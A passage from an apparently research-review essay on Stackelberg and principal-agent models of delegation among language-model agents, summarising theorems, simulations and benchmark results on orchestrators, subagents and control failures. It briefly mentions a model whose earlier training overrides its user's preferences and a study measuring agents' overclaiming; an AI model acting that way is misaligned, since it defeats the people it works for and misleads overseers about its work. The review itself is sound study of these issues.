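|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get stuck in traffic. This is a failure of cooperation, because the cars' joint payoff would be 8 instead of 6 if they took different roads. It is also a failure of control, because the first passenger would rather be on the beachfront road. If the first car took that road, the passengers would get 4 and 6 instead of 2 and 3.

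Sourbut and colleagues divide each kind of failure into a problem of alignment and a problem of capability, which gives four measures between 0 and 1.

- Individual alignment is the similarity between an agent's preferences and its principal's.
- Individual capability is the share of its attainable payoff that an agent achieves, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment is the similarity among the agents' preferences.
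- Collective capability is how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best joint result, for instance by communicating or making commitments.

They prove that any one of these four measures can take any value while the other three stay the same. Even under perfect control, where every agent has its principal's preferences and responds optimally, the principals can lose almost everything they could have gained. This can happen even when collective alignment is also nearly perfect. Small individual mistakes can also destroy almost all of the agents' joint payoff.

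Their main theorem gives an upper limit on the principals' total loss. This limit is the sum of the effects of misaligned agents, individual mistakes and failed cooperation, plus a remainder for cases where the agents' joint payoff gives some principals more weight than the principals' own joint payoff does.

In simulations of small random games, the principals did better as each measure rose, consistent with the theory. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. Alignment was also much easier than capability to estimate from observed play, because an observer can't tell how capable agents are without knowing what else they could have achieved.

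The model would need changes to describe a chain of delegation, where an orchestrator is both an agent and a principal. Sourbut and colleagues suggest that future work extend it to principals who act, and to principals and agents who aren't paired one to one. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026) study a related problem, where people choose which agents to deploy and the best choice depends on what others deploy. They argue for mediating these choices, but their setting adds a choice before the agents' game rather than a chain of agents below it.

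Many of the failures found in tests of real agents don't involve conflicting goals, so it helps to distinguish alignment from capability when interpreting the results. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, compared ways of delegating search tasks and found no consistent gain in accuracy over working without delegation. When a question required information newer than the orchestrator's training data, delegation could make accuracy much worse, but the same model did much better when it used the search tool itself. Orchestrators sent distorted queries, and information was lost between agents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), a simulation of delegated work in 52 professional fields, even the leading models tested corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over long workflows.

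Delegation can also help. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports 1,200 runs in which six models reviewed collections of files and were told either to use subagents or not to. Requiring subagents raised the share of files read from 86.9% to 97.3%. Reading many files is easy to split into separate pieces, and for such tasks we would expect little loss under Chen and colleagues' bound.

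### A proposal without an equilibrium

Tomašev and colleagues' *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes how agents should delegate, starting from practices in human organisations instead of payoff functions. It contains no theorem or experiment corresponding to the results above.

It bases how much authority to hand over on features of the task, such as how serious failure would be, whether the effects can be undone and how easily someone can check the result. An agent drafting an email needs less oversight than one sending it, because a draft is easy to discard. A delegator needs little trust in an agent whose work can be checked by formal proof, but open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or extensive supervision.

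Tomašev and colleagues argue that a delegator's trust in an agent should match the agent's actual ability. A delegator can do the task itself, use a subagent it knows well, or turn to an outside agent, with or without a record of working together. These options have different costs and risks. The paper also borrows the idea that no organisational structure is best for every task. A fixed hierarchy can work for a stable task, while an uncertain task may need people to step in when problems arise.

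In their account of responsibility, Tomašev and colleagues describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that an agent carries out without questioning them. (This isn't the game-theoretic indifference of earlier sections.) If A instructs B and B instructs C, a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain because each instruction looks acceptable on its own. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and either challenge the delegator or ask a person. In a Stackelberg game where each agent moves once, from top to bottom, C has no move for doing either.

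The proposal covers more possible failures than an equilibrium model, but it doesn't predict how much a particular change would help. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) formalises one part of the proposal by learning how much authority to transfer in a given context. It also includes a method for dividing responsibility for errors among the agents in a chain.

### Only one study has three or more levels

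Only one published study, Wang and Zhang's BusiAgent, appears to use a Stackelberg game with three or more levels of language-model agents. BusiAgent is the simulated company with the four-level case study mentioned earlier.

| Study | Question | Levels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoshino | How finely do developers split workflows? | 2 | Theorems |
| Wang | Can a subsidy steer an agent's spending? | 2 | Theorems, test on a real model |
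| *Contracting for LLM Delegation* | Which model does an agent use under a contract? | 2 | Theorems |
| Chen and colleagues | How should an orchestrator divide a task? | 2 | Theorems, tests on real models |
| Hahn and colleagues | Which instructions should models practise on? | 2 | Tests on real models |
| Sourbut and colleagues | When do agents serve their principals well? | No leader | Theorems, simulations |
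| Wang and Zhang | Can a company hierarchy solve business tasks? | 4 | Equilibrium claim, tests on real models |

Wang and Zhang tested BusiAgent on 100 business tasks, and 100 experts gave 941 ratings. The experts rated it 122% higher than the comparison systems at analysing problems and 284% higher at assigning tasks. It also used over three times as many tokens as GPT-4o on the analysis tasks.

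These comparisons test a whole system, including its tools, memory, prompt optimisation and quality checks, so they don't show what the game contributed. Another test removed one role at a time while the system predicted film ratings. Removing the product manager, at the bottom of the case study's hierarchy, raised the prediction error from 0.922 to 1.523, while removing the chief executive raised it only to 0.924. The test therefore provides no evidence that having a leader helped, though predicting ratings may leave a chief executive with little to decide.

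Other work comes close to a third level. Liu and colleagues train agents in longer sequences, but the agents control simulated robots. Zhu's conjectural equilibria cover two language-model agents. *LLM-Empowered Agentic MAC Protocols* (2025) studies a wireless network in which a local base station leads and users' devices follow. A station above them divides the radio resources by fixed rules, so it isn't a player. The paper notes that making it a player would create a nested Stackelberg game, which would need further conditions to guarantee convergence.

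Some designers also rule out deeper delegation. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a research system, subagents have the same search tools as the main agent but can't call subagents of their own. Such designs partly explain the lack of three-level studies.

### Should designers use Stackelberg games?

In *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, Li and Zhu (2025) argue that game theory offers a "unifying design language" for agent workflows. A designer can use it to decide how much autonomy each agent has, what information passes between agents and how their decisions fit together over time.

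Such a language is useful because it exposes problems that tests of individual agents would miss. In Hoshino's model, developers split workflows too finely even if every agent does its job well. The payment chain described earlier also loses output at each level without anyone making a mistake. The models also show what to change, namely the liability share in the first case and the payment rule in the second.

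Some evidence suggests that language models respond to incentives as these games require. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which some models chose contracts and others chose how much effort to make. The models preferred enforceable incentives to arrangements based on trust, and their behaviour moved closer to equilibrium when they deliberated more.

The same review describes an experiment in which a model's earlier alignment training could override its user's preferences. When that happens, an announced reward may have little effect. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, and proposes measuring how strongly an agent responds instead of assuming that it responds optimally. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make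 hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed and scale.

Another objection is that many orchestrators and subagents have the same goal. The nested problems then reduce to a single one, as an earlier section explained, and the leader has no conflict to manage. To fix the lost information and distorted queries that Stojanovska and colleagues describe, agents need better communication, which a subsidy or a penalty wouldn't provide.

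This objection is much weaker when different companies supply the agents. A provider that charges by the token and hides which model it uses has reasons to make choices its customer would not. Tomašev and colleagues expect conflicts of interest to become more important in markets where agents act for different users and organisations. Stackelberg games seem best suited to those markets, and least useful inside a system where one developer writes every agent's instructions.

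A system can also be called a Stackelberg game without fully fitting the model. Garrido-Merchán separates models that are identical or provably equivalent from those that are merely similar, and most of the tested systems are merely similar to Stackelberg games. Their designers describe a leader and followers, but the leader often learns by trial and error, and the followers' payoffs are unknown or invented.

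None of the tests on language models compares an orchestrator that chooses its instructions by predicting how subagents would respond to each option with one that treats their current behaviour as fixed. If both orchestrators were run with the same subagents, any difference in results would measure the value of anticipating responses, which is what distinguishes a Stackelberg leader.
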